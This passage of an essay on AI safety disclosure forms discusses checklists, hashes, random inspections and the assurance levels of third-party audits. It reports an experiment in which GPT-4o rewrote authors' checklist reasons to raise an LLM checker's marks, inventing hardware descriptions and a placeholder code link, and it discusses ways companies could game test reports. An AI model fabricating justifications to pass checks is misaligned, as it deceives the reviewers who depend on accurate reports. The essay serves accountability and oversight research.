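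| Reviewer | A named laboratory, which saw the questions and logs | Citing unnamed "external experts" | A reviewer who depends on the company for work |
| Withheld, and why | Text of the questions, which could help an attacker; a government institute has seen it | Unexplained gaps | An exaggerated reason |

The entries also have to agree with one another. A company that invents a test date has to make it consistent with the build date, the threshold date and the reviewer's own records, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

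A company can still mislead readers in the result field without writing anything false. Suppose M-4's true average is 71%, which is above the threshold, and its scores have a standard deviation of three points between runs. If the company ran the test ten times, the lowest score would be about 66% on average. The company could report only that run and appear to be below the threshold. The form should therefore ask how many runs the company started, as well as how many it counted.

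Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose a technical remedy for this trick in academic papers. An independent service would sign a record of every run, including failed and interrupted ones, using a digital key that the researchers don't hold. Altering a score afterwards would invalidate the signature. Keita and Homan, who have built software for this, accept that it can't reveal runs made entirely outside the system. An AI company with its own data centres could easily make such runs.

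The document field needs a *hash* of the file as well as a web address, because a company can edit its own pages, as Anthropic can with the ones it linked to in its HAIP report. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the company publishes the hash with the form, anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it is the original.

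Hashes work for secret files too. In a checklist answer, *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the public files contain hashes and lengths of the language models' raw responses instead of the responses themselves. M-4's developer could likewise publish hashes of its hazardous questions and show the questions to an inspector a year later. The hashes would prove that the questions hadn't changed, but not that the company had ever tested M-4 on them.

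Companies will probably dislike the deviation field most. Outsiders usually learn of a missed deadline only if the company admits it, as Anthropic did. The field should read "List every departure from your framework, or write 'none'", because questions beginning "Does your organization" got answers with little detail in the HAIP questionnaire. This wording leaves less room for hedging, as do the questions about convictions on Form ADV.

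### A box with a reason attached

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has for years used a form that combines checkboxes with reasons. It introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and a broader one in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they wanted to place "minimal burden on authors". Authors had to answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", but giving a reason was optional.

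The NeurIPS checklist later made giving a reason compulsory. The version reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025) asks for a reason of one or two sentences after every answer, even "n/a", and a "yes" must point to the section of the paper that contains the evidence. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist.

A pointer to the evidence makes an answer much easier to check. If authors answer "yes" to whether they describe their computing resources and cite section 4, readers can look there. Readers can check a safety form the same way only if the company publishes the document it cites.

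Authors also need to feel safe answering "no", because a form that penalizes an honest "no" as heavily as a discovered lie encourages lying. NeurIPS has given mixed guidance on this. In its 2024 guidelines, it warned that a "no" on reproducibility "will not be perceived well by the reviewers", whereas NeurIPS (2026) reminded reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

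Conferences on language processing have used a simpler checklist that doesn't ask for reasons. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but papers with only "yes" answers were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box just to get through the form. They also cite a check at NeurIPS 2019, where authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions but reviewers found it for only 27.7%, so nearly three in ten claims failed the check.

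Even so, Magnusson and colleagues found signs that authors reported more details after the checklist was introduced. A checkbox alone can remind honest people of something they forgot, even if it does little to expose dishonesty.

The language conferences have since moved towards the NeurIPS format. ACL Rolling Review, which manages reviewing for several of them, asks for a section reference with each "yes" and a justification with each "no". According to its *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), conferences now publish the completed checklists of accepted papers, and misleading answers can lead to rejection. Any improvement in the answers could therefore come from publication or the threat of rejection as well as from the format.

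Someone also has to check the links and references in a disclosure. *Position* (2026) reports that in papers from five machine-learning conferences, some links to code were invalid and others led to a folder containing only a brief introductory file. ACL (2026), a conference on language processing, found more than 100 accepted papers citing works that don't exist. Software flagged the suspicious references, people confirmed each one, and the conference rejected the papers. The references were specific enough to check, but the original reviewers had missed them.

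### Can software check the reasons?

In 2024, NeurIPS authors could try an assistant based on the language model GPT-4. It compared each of their checklist answers with their paper and marked the answer as fine or in need of improvement, and only they saw the results (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024, *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*).

The assistant processed 234 submissions and flagged at least eight of the 15 answers in each as needing improvement. A checker this strict can do little to distinguish careful authors from careless ones. Still, 70% of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using it found it useful. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 cited inaccuracy and 14 cited excessive strictness.

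The researchers then tried to cheat by having another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the authors' reasons to get better marks, without changing the papers. GPT-4o had three attempts, and average marks rose on 14 of the 15 questions. It fabricated some of the new reasons. The assistant gave full marks to a description of computer hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper, and to a placeholder web address for the code.

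The assistant didn't open links, so it couldn't have discovered that the address was fake. The hardware description is more worrying, because the assistant had the paper's text and could have noticed that the description wasn't in it. Both models are now old, and a current one might well catch the error. But a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", as Keita and Homan put it, and even a perfect reader can't establish from text alone that an experiment took place.

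A later trial, reported in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026), gave AI agents commands to run when checking 133 tables and figures from 36 papers. For each table or figure, the papers' authors had filled in the command, the expected output, the running time, how much the result might vary, and whether their files could reproduce all, part or none of it.

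After people had reviewed the agents' findings, ten papers received a total of 20 requests to fix or clarify something. Nine requests concerned a single paper, whose authors admitted that several scripts they had listed as available were missing. All 20 problems were eventually settled, though not always by full reproduction. Limits on time or resources ruled that out for 68 of the 133 items.

Dong and colleagues also repeated the audits of those ten papers with and without the authors' answers. The agents flagged 72% of results for the authors to act on without the answers and 58% with them. Some of this drop is desirable, since an author may have a good explanation for a gap, such as private data. In one case, though, the agents were stricter with the answers, which showed that the authors had promised a script that was missing.

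In another case, the answers led the agents away from a problem. The authors had written that a table came from saved results, and all three agents given that answer checked only the saved results. An agent without it examined the code that generated the data and found a threshold that differed from the paper's. Someone checking M-4's form should therefore spend part of the time on records the company didn't point to.

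### Six hundred hours or four?

NHTSA estimates that a self-driving car company needs about 600 hours to produce a VSSA, including 90 for the section on testing and 25 for the one on cybersecurity. At $117.66 an hour, the estimated cost of an engineering manager's time, the report would cost $70,596. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* gives three to four hours for the newer HAIP form, which would cost less than $500 at the same rate.

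The two estimates measure different work. NHTSA's covers planning, writing and publishing a report from scratch. The OECD's covers completing a form, much of which consists of yes/no questions with optional explanations, and it depends on "the availability of information and internal coordination". The OECD's figure may not include the work of finding out who tested what. Neither figure includes the safety tests.

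As far as their explanations show, neither body timed a sample of companies to reach its figure. NHTSA has kept its estimate since 2017 on the grounds that nobody has told it the figure is wrong. The OECD wants organisations to take part, so it has a reason to make the form sound quick. It gave the same estimate for the first HAIP form, on which Microsoft submitted 60 pages. To write those in four hours, Microsoft would have had to finish a page every four minutes.

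These figures therefore can't show that set fields are cheaper than free text. The cost of the M-4 item would depend mainly on the company's records. If each item took six hours, a form covering ten promises would take 60 hours and cost about $7,000 at NHTSA's rate. A company with no test log would spend much more, mostly on testing it had already promised to do.

### Secrets, bad measures and empty forms

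A company may reasonably refuse to publish its test questions, which could help an attacker, or the methods it used to draw out a model's abilities, which competitors could copy. The test date, the model build tested and the score reveal much less. If the form has a separate field for each item, a company can withhold the sensitive ones and still disclose the rest.

Different readers can also see different parts of the information. The public could see the score, the threshold and the hash, an outside reviewer could see the logs, and a government institute could see the most hazardous material, as STREAM recommends. For anything withheld from the public, the company should state what kind of material it is, why it is secret, who has seen it and when the company will reconsider. A company would find it harder to reuse one sentence throughout, as Anthropic did for the Transparency Index, if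 it also had to name a reader and a date for each entry.

Reasons are more useful when somebody can test them. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires authors whose code won't run on its own to explain why, and suggests reasons such as a need for specialised hardware or commercial software. A reviewer can usually tell whether an experiment needs special hardware, such as a robot. For AI safety tests, the reviewer should also say whether the conclusion depends on the withheld material, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its study. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company withholds something without an adequate reason, auditors draw an adverse inference, much as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would.

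A standard form could also lock in a bad measure. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are already retiring some of theirs. The form should standardize the questions about a test but let each company choose the test. This makes companies harder to compare, because they will choose different tests. When a company changes tests, it could report results from both the old and the new one once, so that readers can connect the two series. The form also needs a revision date, given that the 12 elements of the VSSA haven't changed since 2017.

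Companies will also learn what earns approval. They may choose easy tests, set generous thresholds or train their models on the questions. More fields won't prevent this, but random checks can make false entries risky. Suppose a form has 20 evidence fields and four contain false claims. An inspector who chose three fields at random and examined them thoroughly would find at least one false claim about 51% of the time. The company wouldn't know in advance which three to prepare. How much this deters the company depends on the penalty, and truthfully reported results from an uninformative test would still pass.

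The objection about participation is the hardest to answer. NeurIPS can require its checklist because researchers want to publish there, but no AI company needs to appear on a list of voluntary reports. Many have already stopped preparing reports for the Transparency Index.

A form could have a short core, the first six fields in the M-4 table, and show any other fields a company skipped as blank. It should also accept "no" as an answer, which the VSSA does not, so that a company that broke one promise can still report on the others. These changes would make it easier to take part, but companies would still need a reason to do so. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, and that insurers could offer better terms to customers who use audited models.

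### What an auditor would see

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues give several reasons for going beyond public disclosure, besides the need to keep some details confidential. They expect companies to publish less as criminals and hostile states use AI more. A company may use its riskiest models only internally, where customers can't test them. Staff who judge their own company's product face pressure to release it on time.

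They also warn that a true statement about one system can mislead people about the company. M-4 might match its form in every field while a version of it for a special customer has weaker safeguards. Giving M-4 a new tool or relaxing one of its filters could also make the product more dangerous, even if the model stayed the same. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

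The table summarises their four levels of assurance. They describe the costs as loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors would see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with some filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
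| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Every model, the training data and internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| 4 | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Entirely new ways of cheating |

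They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders among them. At level 2, M-4's auditors would rerun a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined was the one customers were using. This would close two of the gaps in the form, but it would cost at least 14 times NHTSA's estimate for a VSSA. Level 2 therefore makes little sense for a small firm that only builds on other companies' models, and the proposal doesn't cover such firms.

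To protect secrets, auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored computers. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. The test environment should also stop the company from watching the auditors' tests, so it can't prepare its models for them. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or redacted version.

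Readers would then have to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger, citing Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs at the companies they audit. For level 3, they want someone other than the company to pay for the audit.

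Parts of the proposal have already been tried. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of OpenMined's software for protecting both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The proposal also counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. Three of the proposal's authors work at METR. The review came before the proposal, so it wasn't designed to test the four levels.

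METR's later study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating doesn't fit the levels neatly. METR's access to staff and internal data resembles level 2, but it couldn't query the unreleased models, and even level 1 assumes that auditors can query the models they are assessing.
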